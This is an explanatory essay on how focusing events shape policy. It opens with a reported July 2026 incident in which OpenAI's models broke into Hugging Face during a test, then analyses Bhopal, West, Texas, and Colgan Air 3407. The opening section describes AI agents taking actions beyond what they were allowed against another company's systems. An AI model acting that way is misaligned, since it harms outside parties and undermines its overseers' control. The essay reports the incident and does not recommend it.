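# How dramatic AI incidents reshape policy on open-weight models

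## Focusing events, policy windows and the difference between open and closed models

Governments write many of their safety rules in the months after something has gone badly wrong, and those rules do not always address what went wrong. This problem reached AI in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where anyone can download AI models, during a test. Nobody outside OpenAI can obtain a copy of the models that broke in, yet within days the industry was arguing about downloadable ones. Political scientists have studied shifts in debate like this one for some forty years, mostly in the United States after oil spills, school shootings and terrorist attacks, and their work gives good reasons to expect them.

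### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People often call such models open-source, but a developer can publish the weights without releasing the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service or a partner's. Either kind can be set up as an AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps by using tools, running code and acting on other systems.

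Publishing a model's weights is a concern for governments for three reasons. First, anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. A fairly short round of further training is often enough to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and any filter the developer built around the model works only if the new operator runs it. Second, the developer cannot monitor use or suspend suspicious accounts, because the model runs on other people's machines and sends no records back. Third, nobody can recall a release. If a dangerous ability comes to light a month later, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who downloaded the old one still have it.

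Defenders of open weights point to benefits of the same properties. Researchers outside the large laboratories can examine and test the model without asking permission. A hospital or ministry can run it on its own hardware and keep its data in-house. A business that builds on it need not worry that the supplier will raise the price or withdraw the product, and security teams can use it for work that a closed service might refuse. Defenders also argue that it would be dangerous for a handful of companies to control every capable model.

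How much the three properties matter depends on the type of incident. In a misuse incident, people direct an AI model to do harm, and closed weights give the developer ways to detect and stop a criminal customer. In a loss-of-control incident, an AI agent does harm by taking actions that no person directed. Prevention then depends more on what the agent could access and who was monitoring it, and keeping the weights closed doesn't by itself make a developer's own tests safe. Open weights still matter in these incidents, because if an agent running on them went out of control, its developer would also be unable to intervene.

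### What makes an event focal

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984, and he used it loosely. It covered crises and disasters, but also symbols that suddenly catch on and the personal experiences of politicians. One of his examples was the CAT scanner, which became a symbol of rising medical costs. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, narrowed the idea in 1997 so that he could measure it. In short, a focusing event is a sudden, rare, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that draws attention to a problem. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper that Birkland co-wrote, give his full definition, which has five elements:

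- The event is sudden. A flu pandemic that health officials can see coming for months does not qualify, however bad it gets.
- It is relatively rare. Birkland has since suggested that if events of one type become frequent, they may stop working as focusing events at all.
- It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, and it still qualifies.
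- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest. An air crash kills many people at once while road accidents kill them a few at a time, which is why aviation produces more focusing events than driving does, although flying is safer.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously". Officials and companies therefore get no head start in explaining it.

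Birkland defines a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. The definition is narrower than everyday usage. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that Covid-19 does not meet it, since experts had expected a pandemic and the harm was neither sudden nor confined to one place. Other work, including *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, still calls the pandemic a prime example of a focusing event.

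For *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded each event's deaths and property damage, estimated how many people it might reasonably affect, and looked for its effects over the following two years. More damage and more news coverage were associated with more attention to the problem. He also found that post-disaster politics differed substantially from one field to another, according to his summary on the Scholars Strategy Network's page *Thomas A. Birkland*.

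Organised groups account for much of the difference. Birkland's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare compare what witnesses told Congress. Witnesses at hearings on a particular earthquake talked mainly about relief for the victims, while those at hearings on earthquakes in general talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. Hurricane witnesses talked about relief in both situations. Birkland's explanation is that there is more politics in earthquakes, where people had a standing prevention programme to argue for. In a draft conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) recalls that after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups came to Congress more often than before and named the ship, while oil companies came less often and spoke of spills in general. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the nuclear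 industry was eager to testify, because it could present the accident as proof that its backup systems worked.

In his next book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked whether governments learn anything from the events that draw their attention. According to a 2007 review of the book, also titled *Lessons of Disaster*, policymakers learn when they take in what the disaster revealed and "purposefully apply it" to the design of better policies. A new law does not prove that this has happened. DeLeo and colleagues note that many post-disaster laws do little more than send extra money to existing programmes.

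The clearest figures come from natural hazards. Engineers and planners have long held that money spent before a flood or an earthquake does more good than money spent after it, and one study that Birkland cites found that each dollar spent on prevention brought four dollars of benefit. Yet from 1988 to mid-1996, a federal grant programme for prevention received less than 2 percent of what went to general disaster relief, and its money became available only after a disaster. Politicians gain much more from fast and generous relief than from prevention. Birkland's model of learning therefore relies on experience that builds up over several events, and in later work he described learning by state and local governments as rare. A single disaster can still change policy, however. The *Exxon Valdez* spill broke a long deadlock in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 substantially changed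 how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

### How a proposal meets a problem

None of this explains why policymakers adopt one remedy over another. Kingdon based his answer on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that run side by side, each at its own pace. The first is problems competing for attention. The second is policy proposals, which specialists draft, circulate and water down over years until they look workable and affordable. The third is politics, which covers elections, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and a favourable political climate coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that most windows close before anyone has used them.

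The difference in speed matters most here. Attention can jump to a new problem overnight and move on within weeks, but a serious proposal takes years to prepare, so someone who starts drafting on the day of the disaster will usually be late. Kingdon, quoted by Cairney and Zahariadis, wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He called these people policy entrepreneurs. They offer ready-made proposals, which are measures drafted or advocated before the event and put forward again as the answer to it. Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only when they know that a solution already exists, so a field that has a proposal ready is more likely to get a policy window in the first place.

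The USA Patriot Act is the standard example. Congress passed it within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks to make terrorism easier to prosecute and to widen intelligence gathering. Birkland observes that the American right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years.

An open policy window does not guarantee a law. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes a later refinement by Herweg and colleagues, who distinguish between when an issue gets onto the agenda and when a government can actually decide on it. At that second stage, the outcome depends on vetoes and party numbers. Signé also reports research on large technology companies that raise a problem, offer their own platforms as its solution and pay for the lobbying. In AI, the same company's model may also have caused the incident.

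The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at longer periods. They found that a policy field can stay almost unchanged for decades while a small circle controls both how people see the issue and who gets to decide it, which they call a policy monopoly. When outsiders break in, change comes quickly. A dramatic event can be mistaken for the cause of such a change, as happened with civilian nuclear power in the United States. Birkland reports that Baumgartner and Jones found that the closed circle of the Atomic Energy Commission and one congressional committee had already collapsed by 1974, and with it any real prospect for new reactors. The Three Mile Island accident, which many people believe killed the industry, came five years later.

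The political scientist Deborah Stone uses the term "causal story" for an account of who or what is to blame for a harm. Such an account makes some remedies look natural and others irrelevant. After the shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, people blamed easy access to guns, violent video games and music, lax parenting, and too little money for prevention in schools. Each explanation implied a different remedy. Congress enacted harsher penalties and more money for school security, which Birkland attributes to limits on what Congress could do. It does not run schools, it can hardly restrict the content of entertainment, and the gun lobby had blocked gun control. The remedy therefore reflected Congress's powers more than any account of the cause. Causal stories can also shape responses to AI incidents. If people blame an intrusion on careless testing, they will ask for rules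 about testing. If they take it as a sign of how dangerous capable models have become, rules about publishing weights start to look natural.

Birkland once thought that a focusing event would narrow such disputes by making causes clearer, but his 2019 draft withdraws that view. He now expects a burst of competing explanations and proposals in the first days, followed by a narrowing as people notice what is unconstitutional, too expensive or politically hopeless. This timing favours opponents of change, who can often just wait, while reformers have to push their ideas before the alarm fades.

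### Matching measures to causes

One can check, at least roughly, whether the rules that follow an event fit it. The method is to compare two lists. The first comes from the official investigation and contains every contributing factor, meaning a condition that the investigators found to have helped bring the event about. The other contains the provisions that lawmakers and regulators adopted in the event's name, taken one by one, because a single act can hold provisions of very different kinds. Each provision then falls into a class:

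- An on-target measure acts on at least one contributing factor of the event that prompted it.
- A hazard-level measure lowers the same general danger without acting on a contributing factor of that event.
- An off-target measure acts neither on the contributing factors nor on the same general danger.

Each provision should also be listed with how long after the event it came and whether it had already been proposed. The delay shows whether the drafters could have used the investigators' findings. If the proposal existed before the event, the event gave the idea an opening but did not produce it.

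The September 11 attacks are a convenient test case because Birkland has written about several of the measures that followed. His 2019 draft covers aviation, and *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) covers the decision to move the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters, into the new Department of Homeland Security.

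| Measure | Relation to the attacks | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter passenger screening | The hijackers got box cutters and sprays past the checkpoints | On-target |
| Secured cockpits | The hijackers could force their way to the controls | On-target |
| Better bomb detection | The weapons were not bombs, but bombs are another danger to airliners | Hazard-level |
| Moving FEMA into the new department | The emergency response had gone reasonably well, and FEMA had no power to prevent attacks | Off-target |

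A ready-made proposal can fit the problem well. Most of the aviation measures were familiar to specialists long before 2001, and so was the idea that attackers might rush a cockpit. Birkland points out in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013) that the Department of Homeland Security was created two days before the commission that was to investigate the attacks, which reported only in 2004. The screening and cockpit measures fitted anyway, because those failures were plain to everyone. Haste should do more harm where a cause is technical and takes a year to find.

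The same 2013 brief supports comparing provisions with findings. Birkland sorts official responses to disaster into five patterns. In one of them, an investigation takes place and policy changes, but the changes have little or nothing to do with what the investigators recommended. Only one pattern combines a thorough inquiry with changes that follow from it. His example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after which NASA inspected heat shields much more closely and acted against the falling foam that could damage a shuttle's wings.

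The method has some serious weaknesses. Investigators disagree about causes, and how a measure is classified can depend on which list of causes one starts from. For example, the September 11 commission mostly criticized the FBI and the CIA and gave relatively little space to airport security, which Birkland considers an important part of why the plot succeeded. Official reports can also be poor evidence, because some state the obvious or protect the officials who commissioned them. Birkland also warns that investigators tend to recommend what suits their own profession, as when engineers call for more spending on infrastructure.

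An inquiry can also blame so many factors that almost any provision addresses at least one of them. A match is easier to find when the inquiry lists thirty factors than when it lists two. It helps somewhat to also check which factors no measure addressed, which is often more revealing than the number of matches.

Whether a measure counts as hazard-level or off-target depends on how broadly the danger is defined. If the danger is a terrorist attack and its aftermath, someone could argue that the reorganisation of FEMA belongs at hazard level, since it would help to limit the damage. Birkland would reply that the reorganisation left the country worse at handling natural disasters and did little for anything else, but the classes do not measure results. An on-target measure can be badly designed or never enforced. A hazard-level measure may save more lives than a precise correction of the last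 accident, particularly when the next one is likely to happen differently.

The choice of cases is also biased. Birkland concedes that scholars of focusing events tend to study fields prone to disasters, and the events people remember are often the ones that produced a law. A set of famous accidents will therefore overstate how often accidents lead to new policy. It is better evidence of how well the measures that did pass fit the problem.

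## Chemical disasters: Bhopal in 1984 and West, Texas, in 2013

The gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984 and the fertiliser explosion at West, Texas, in 2013 are good cases for matching measures to causes. People still argue about what set off each accident, but investigators broadly agree on the conditions that made it so deadly, and safety rules can change those conditions.

### The leak at Bhopal

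A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide made pesticides at Bhopal, where it stored a large quantity of methyl isocyanate. This liquid ingredient gives off heat when it mixes with water, and its vapour injures the eyes and lungs. Late on 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank. The liquid heated up, the pressure rose, and shortly after midnight a safety valve opened. More than 40 tons of gas escaped while many residents were asleep, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

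The council reports that close to 3,800 people died immediately and that up to 200,000 suffered illness, disability or early death. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000. The range is wide partly because nobody knew how many people lived in the shanty town beside the plant.

Four safeguards should have prevented the release or weakened it:

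- Refrigeration should have kept the liquid cold enough to slow its reaction with water, but managers had shut it down in June. A timeline in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (1985), an engineering journal, puts the storage temperature after that at about 15 to 20°C. Union Carbide's similar plant at Institute, West Virginia, never let it rise above 5°C. Staff at Bhopal also disconnected the temperature alarm instead of resetting it, so they had no automatic warning of a reaction.
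- A scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas. It had been out of order since 23 October, according to ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents.
- A flare tower should have burned whatever got past the scrubber. It was out of service because of corroded pipes.
- A water curtain was the last defence, but it could only knock down vapour near the ground.

The gas leak at Bhopal killed so many people because there was a settlement next to the plant. The gas left residents disoriented, and many ran out of their homes into the cloud. The National Research Council attributes the equipment failures to management, which had cut staff, handled changes to procedures badly and failed to act on problems found in inspections. The local government knew of some of these problems but was reluctant to press a large employer.

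Nobody has established how the water got in. The engineering magazine JPT estimates that about 200 gallons entered the tank and names operator error and sabotage as possible causes. Union Carbide has long maintained that a worker let it in deliberately. The cause matters much less for prevention than for blame, because a plant with its refrigeration, scrubber and flare in working order would have had a far better chance of containing the reaction.

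### Why the United States waited for a second leak

Bhopal drew attention around the world, yet Congress passed no law in response for nearly two years. The most likely reason is that Americans could see it as a foreign disaster, since the victims lived in India. Comparison with the plant at Institute was also reassuring. The two plants had similar designs, but a later review cited by the National Research Council concluded that Bhopal's safety equipment and procedures were far below Institute's standard. By that account, the disaster happened because the company neglected a good design, which American plants had not done.

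That story became much harder to defend in August 1985. Union Carbide had paused production at Institute after Bhopal, and shortly after it restarted, the plant leaked aldicarb oxime, another pesticide ingredient. About 100 people went to hospital. Nobody died, and the accident was minor next to Bhopal, but it happened in the United States, at the plant that had looked like the safe one. The National Research Council attributes the 1986 law to both accidents. It is hard to say how much each contributed, since members of Congress had held hearings and introduced bills before the second leak.

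Congress also had an existing proposal and a bill to attach it to. Labour and environmental groups had campaigned for years for a "right to know" about hazardous chemicals, and some states and cities, including New Jersey, had already passed such laws. Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, needed renewing because its taxes expired in 1985. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act as one title of the Superfund renewal in 1986.

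### What the right-to-know law did

The emergency planning half of the Act created state commissions and local committees where officials, firefighters and companies prepare for chemical accidents. Plants must notify the authorities of dangerous releases. The reporting half requires companies to tell state and local authorities which hazardous chemicals they hold, roughly how much, and where. Many manufacturers must also report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes those figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

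Emergency planning addresses part of what went wrong at Bhopal, because residents who know what the plant stores and what to do in a leak are less likely to run into the gas. But the Act did not require a company to keep its refrigeration running, repair a scrubber or justify a large stock of such a dangerous chemical, so a plant with all of Bhopal's faults could have complied by filing accurate paperwork.

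The inventory is the part of the Act with the clearest numbers. Reported releases of the chemicals that the EPA had tracked from the start fell by nearly half between 1988 and 2000. *Pollution as News* (1995), by the economist James Hamilton, found that the companies involved lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in 1989 when the EPA first published the data. *Information as Regulation* (1997), by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

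These results are good evidence that publicity alone can change what companies do, although the drop of nearly half probably overstates the effect. Companies estimate their own releases, and some of the drop came from new ways of estimating. Other pollution rules were also getting stricter at the time.

However, the inventory records how much a plant emits over a year, which is mostly a different danger from a sudden leak. A tank that never leaks adds almost nothing to the total, no matter how dangerous its contents are. The Bhopal tank would have added very little before the night it leaked.

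### Rules on process safety

Chemical engineers began working on prevention well before Congress did. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers launched an initiative in February 1985 and by September had set up a Center for Chemical Process Safety with close to 40 member companies. Process safety means systematically looking for ways a chemical process could fail, and managing equipment, procedures and staff to prevent those failures. In 1989 the center published a list of twelve elements that a process safety programme needs.

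Congress took up the idea in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. It told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write a process safety standard with at least 14 elements, and the EPA to write rules to protect people living around plants. It also created the Chemical Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue rules. OSHA finished its standard in 1992. The EPA published a list of regulated substances in 1994 and the main rule, the Risk Management Program, in 1996. Companies that hold more than a set amount of a listed substance must work out the worst plausible accident, run a prevention programme, coordinate with local emergency services and file a plan with the EPA.

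These rules closely match what went wrong at Bhopal. The OSHA standard requires employers to maintain critical equipment, train operators, and review any change to a process before making it. Nobody did this kind of review at Bhopal before the refrigeration and alarm were shut off.

So the measures that fitted best came between seven and a half and eleven and a half years after the disaster. One plausible reason is that nobody had a process safety rule ready in 1986, while right-to-know laws already existed. By 1990 the engineers had produced something regulators could adapt.

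Other accidents had added to the pressure by then. An explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in October 1989, while Congress was working on the amendments. The EPA wrote in its *Response to Comments* (2023) on a later rule that Congress had disasters like Bhopal in mind. This sequence fits Birkland's view that learning is cumulative.

### The explosion at West

The Risk Management Program applies only to substances on the EPA's list, which does not include ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that is normally stable but can detonate in a fire. On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a small farm supplier in central Texas, and about twenty minutes later roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. Twelve emergency responders and three members of the public died. The Chemical Safety Board (2016) counted more than 260 injured,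 and the blast damaged more than 150 buildings.

In its preliminary findings, the Chemical Safety Board described storage in a wooden warehouse with wooden bins and a large amount of combustible seed, which probably made the fire more intense. The building had no sprinklers, according to the left-wing World Socialist Web Site's (2016) account of the final report. Texas had no statewide fire code, and state law prevented most small rural counties from adopting their own.

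The town had also grown up to the plant's edge. The Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) documents damage to an intermediate school, a middle school, a nursing home and an apartment complex. Part of the intermediate school burned, but it was not full of children because the explosion happened shortly before eight in the evening. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that the board looked at 40 Texas sites that store the same fertiliser and found that 83 percent were within a quarter of a mile of a home.

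Several agencies could have noticed the danger, and each had a reason why it did not:

- OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985, according to the trade magazine ISHN. It did have a rule on storing ammonium nitrate, but the rule was part of a standard on explosives, and few people in the fertiliser business knew about it, as the Texas Farm Bureau reported from the board's findings. The board found no evidence of citations under it between 1999 and 2013, according to DTN's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016). Six months after the explosion, OSHA cited the company for 24 violations.
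- The Department of Homeland Security ran a programme to keep dangerous chemicals from terrorists. West Fertilizer had not reported its 120,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate to the department, so no inspector came.
- The EPA did have West Fertilizer in the Risk Management Program, but because of its tanks of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that farmers also use as fertiliser. The plan covered the ammonia, and the ammonia tanks were not what exploded.

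These gaps harmed the responders. The board's lead investigator, Johnnie Banks, concluded that training and reference materials had not adequately warned them that the fertiliser could detonate in a fire, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *West Report Calls for OSHA, EPA Regulatory Changes* (2016). The 1986 right-to-know law, passed in response to Bhopal, should have helped, but it exempts some agricultural uses of fertiliser from reporting, and the board found significant confusion about how far that exemption goes.

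### Accident or arson

The board never established how the fire started. According to Safety News Alert, the board left open three possible causes: faulty wiring, a short circuit in an electric golf cart, and arson. Faulty wiring was plausible, since an insurer's surveys in 2007 and 2008 had recorded exposed 440-volt wiring and a damaged cord.

In May 2016, less than four months after the Chemical Safety Board's final report, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. Its investigators had tested and eliminated every accidental and natural cause that they considered plausible, and the bureau offered a reward of up to $50,000 for information leading to an arrest. Critics objected that ruling out the accidents one has thought of is not positive evidence of arson, and the standard American guide for fire investigators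 warns against that inference. The board did not change its position. In October 2021, its *Status Change Summary* (2021) on another of its recommendations still described the board as "unable to determine the exact cause of the fire".

Even if the bureau is right that someone set the fire at West, it took a wooden building full of combustible material to turn that fire into an explosion that killed fifteen people. As at Bhopal, conditions at the site caused most of the harm. But the arson finding has helped opponents of regulation, because blaming a crime makes storage rules seem irrelevant. When the EPA asked in 2022 for views on adding ammonium nitrate to its list, the Fertilizer Institute, the industry's main trade association, argued that the programme would not have prevented past incidents, one of which was a deliberate crime.

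### A rule that kept changing

President Obama signed an executive order on chemical safety on 1 August 2013, less than four months after the West explosion and two and a half years before the Chemical Safety Board finished its report. The order told agencies to review their rules and asked for proposals on the safe storage, handling and sale of ammonium nitrate.

In 2015, OSHA tried to act quickly by narrowing an exemption that had kept many farm suppliers outside its process safety standard. Trade groups sued, arguing that the change needed a full public rulemaking, and won. David Michaels, who led OSHA at the time, was disappointed. He explained in an investigation republished by Radio Free (2020) that a rulemaking would have taken many years. Even if OSHA had won, the standard would not have covered ammonium nitrate, the substance that exploded, because OSHA's process safety list omits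 it too.

The EPA published its own changes to the Risk Management Program on 13 January 2017, a week before Obama left office. They included reviews of safer technologies, investigations into the root causes of accidents, outside audits, emergency exercises with local responders, and more information for the public. Campaigners had wanted several of these for years, particularly the safer-technology reviews. The changes did not add ammonium nitrate to the list of covered chemicals, although the board had recommended listing it a year earlier.

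Later changes to the rule followed changes of president. The Trump administration paused the rule's key provisions, and most never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). In December 2019 the EPA rescinded most of the new prevention requirements and some of the disclosure rules, even though explosions at the TPC Group chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, had forced 50,000 people to evacuate three weeks earlier.

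Under President Biden, the EPA restored many of the 2017 requirements in March 2024 and added some new ones. That December, it rejected an industry petition against the rule. In March 2025, with Trump back in office, the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to rescind or weaken much of what the rule added. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* calls the proposal "a near-complete reversal". The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described it as a proposal in August, as did the campaign group Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* in late September.

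EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) justifies the cutback by arguing that the 2024 requirements duplicate OSHA's and that no specific data show that some of them reduce accidents. It estimates savings of about $235 million to $240 million a year, around $169 million of which would come from dropping the requirement to put safer technologies into practice. The cost argument deserves weight. The argument about data is weaker, because most of the 2017 provisions never took effect and many of the 2024 ones were not due to apply until 2027, so there has been little chance to collect data.

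Supporters of stricter rules point to the accident record. *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* (Gross, 2026) reports that chemical releases that killed or injured people rose by nearly 50 percent in recent years. The EPA estimated that accidents at the plants in the programme cost society more than $540 million a year. These figures don't measure how many of those accidents the 2024 rule would have prevented.

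### The missing substance

Through all these changes, the EPA has never added ammonium nitrate to the list. The Chemical Safety Board urged the agency to cover it in 2002, eleven years before the explosion, and in 2013 Senator Barbara Boxer called the EPA's failure to do so "outrageous". After the 2017 rule left it out, the EPA told the board that it planned no immediate action. The board then closed its recommendation and marked the EPA's response unacceptable, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2019).

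The Biden administration came closer to adding ammonium nitrate to the list. The EPA called it a "priority chemical" for a coming review and asked for public comment on it in 2022, and the Chemical Safety Board reopened its recommendation, according to the board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023). A stockpile of the chemical had exploded in the port of Beirut in 2020, killing more than 200 people. But when the EPA answered the comments in December 2023, it said the question was outside the scope of that rulemaking and promised to consider it later. The summary of the February 2026 proposal includes no change to the list.

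In the comments, New Jersey's environmental regulator and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, supported listing the fertiliser. The mining and explosives industries replied that it is stable when handled properly and that other agencies already regulate it. The explosives makers added that every serious incident they knew of involved bad storage, which good industry practice would have prevented. That is probably true, but West Fertilizer was not following good practice, so it is a better argument for an enforceable storage rule than against one. Several commenters cited a Homeland Security programme as an existing safeguard, but West Fertilizer had failed to report to it, and Congress let it expire in July 2023.

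The Agricultural Retailers Association argued that a Clean Air Act programme was the wrong tool for an explosive, according to Feedstuffs, but it supported ending the farm exemption in the right-to-know law. The Fertilizer Institute suggested the same change and also proposed extending OSHA's storage rule. Either change would have addressed a contributing factor, and the storage rule would arguably have done so more directly than listing ammonium nitrate under the Clean Air Act programme. Listing would have made the company work out how far an explosion could reach and discuss it with the fire department, but it would not by itself have replaced the wooden bins. A company that did not report its stock to one agency also might not have reported it to another.

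The EPA relied on advice. It had joined other agencies in publishing guidance on storing ammonium nitrate, and it later produced a fact sheet on fertiliser retailers' reporting duties, which satisfied another of the board's recommendations. Texas went further than the federal government with a 2015 law, House Bill 942, which lets fire marshals inspect ammonium nitrate storage sites and requires owners to keep combustible material at least 30 feet from the chemical.

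### Comparing the two responses

| Measure | Prompted by | What it acts on | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans and chemical inventories (1986) | Bhopal and Institute | Unprepared residents and responders | On-target |
| Toxics Release Inventory (1986) | Bhopal and Institute | Mostly routine pollution | Off-target |
| Process safety standard (1992) and Risk Management Program (1996) | Bhopal and later accidents | Neglected equipment, unsafe changes, poor training | On-target |
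| Texas House Bill 942 (2015) | West | Combustible material near the fertiliser, lack of inspections | On-target |
| EPA rule of 2017 | West | Accidents involving listed substances | Hazard-level |
| Adding ammonium nitrate to the EPA's list | Proposed before West and again after it | Hazard of the substance that exploded | On-target, but never adopted |

Two of these classifications are open to dispute. If the danger is toxic chemicals in general rather than sudden releases, the Toxics Release Inventory belongs at hazard level. The 2017 rule's emergency exercises could count as on-target, because poor emergency planning contributed to the deaths at West and the company was already in the programme. But the exercises would have covered its ammonia, so the firefighters might well have practised for a gas leak rather than an explosion.

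Bhopal led to a lasting right-to-know law that only partly addressed the disaster's causes, and rules that addressed them better came years later. West led to a federal rule that left out the substance that exploded and that the next administration reversed. The West rule fit its disaster less well even though it took nearly four years, compared with less than two for the right-to-know law. The agency also had a full investigation to work from and a well-targeted proposal that was more than a decade old. The proposal was evidently not enough when the companies it would bind opposed it and the agency could satisfy the president's order with other measures.

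A simpler explanation for the difference in durability is that Congress wrote the 1986 Act and only Congress can repeal it, whereas the 2017 rule rested on an agency's discretion, which a new administration can reverse. People who used the data, including fire departments, journalists and residents, also had a reason to defend the right-to-know law. The EPA loosened reporting for the Toxics Release Inventory in 2006, and Congress restored the old requirements in 2009. The process safety rules that Congress ordered in 1990 have lasted as well. The 2026 proposal would cut back later additions to the Risk Management Program but keep its basic duties from 1996, and the program would still not cover ammonium nitrate.

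## Aviation disasters: Colgan Air 3407 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Rules made after air crashes should match the causes better than rules made after chemical accidents do. The United States has had a permanent crash investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), since 1967, and flight recorders let it reconstruct an accident almost second by second. Even so, the best-known American aviation rule of recent decades, which requires airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, followed the crash of Colgan Air 3407, whose pilots both had more than that. The law that Congress passed after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes matched their causes much better, although parts of it took effect late and Congress waived one of its deadlines.

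### An investigator without the power to make rules

*Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the NTSB's report on the Colgan crash, explains that Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable cause of transport accidents, recommend changes and judge how well other agencies prevent accidents. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes and enforces the rules for flying, so NTSB investigators can criticise the regulator without having to defend rules of their own. The law also bars lawyers from using NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to fight over the wording.

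The arrangement's weakness is that the FAA can reject the Board's recommendations. The Board sent it more than 20 after the Colgan crash, and its chairman, Deborah Hersman, complained that the FAA often failed to act on the Board's recommendations, according to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash*. Before the crash, the Board had already made recommendations on several subjects, including stall training, fatigue and pilots' records.

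### The crash near Buffalo

Colgan Air was a regional airline that flew for Continental Airlines. On the night of 12 February 2009, its Flight 3407, a turboprop from Newark, was approaching Buffalo, New York. The crew slowed the aircraft for landing, and its speed fell from about 180 knots to 131 in less than half a minute. The instruments showed this clearly, but neither pilot reacted.

At that point the stick shaker went off, vibrating the control column to warn that the wing was close to a stall, in which air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and it loses lift. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose and adding power. The captain added some power but pulled the column back, which raised the nose, and the wing stalled. A second device, the stick pusher, then pushed the nose down automatically three times, and he pulled against it. The co-pilot retracted the flaps without being asked.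 Less than half a minute after the first warning, the aircraft hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

The Board named the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause. It also listed four contributing factors:

- The crew failed to monitor the airspeed.
- They broke the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unrelated conversation below 10,000 feet.
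- The captain managed the flight badly.
- Colgan's procedures for choosing approach speeds in icing conditions were inadequate.

Ice on the wings was not to blame, because it had little effect on how the aircraft flew.

In its 46 findings, the NTSB concluded that the captain's reaction did not match his training and looked like "startle and confusion". It also found the training itself flawed, because airlines taught pilots to recognise an approaching stall but not how to recover from a full one. The captain had failed four FAA flight tests, three of them before Colgan hired him, and had mentioned only one of those three on his application. Colgan's own training records were not detailed enough for the company to see how often he had done badly.

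The Board found that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but it could not determine how much this contributed to the crash, and after a debate it left fatigue off the list of contributing factors. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle on two cargo flights, and both pilots had rested in the airline's crew room at Newark, which was not meant for sleeping.

### Where the 1,500-hour rule came from

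The captain had 3,379 hours of flying experience and the first officer had 2,244, so the new 1,500-hour minimum would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit on the night of the crash.

In the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act, which President Obama signed on 1 August 2010, Congress required every airline pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate. Captains already needed this certificate, which takes at least 1,500 flight hours to earn. First officers had needed only a commercial pilot's certificate, and regional airlines had commonly hired them with as few as 250 hours. The new requirement would take effect in August 2013 even if the FAA wrote no rule.

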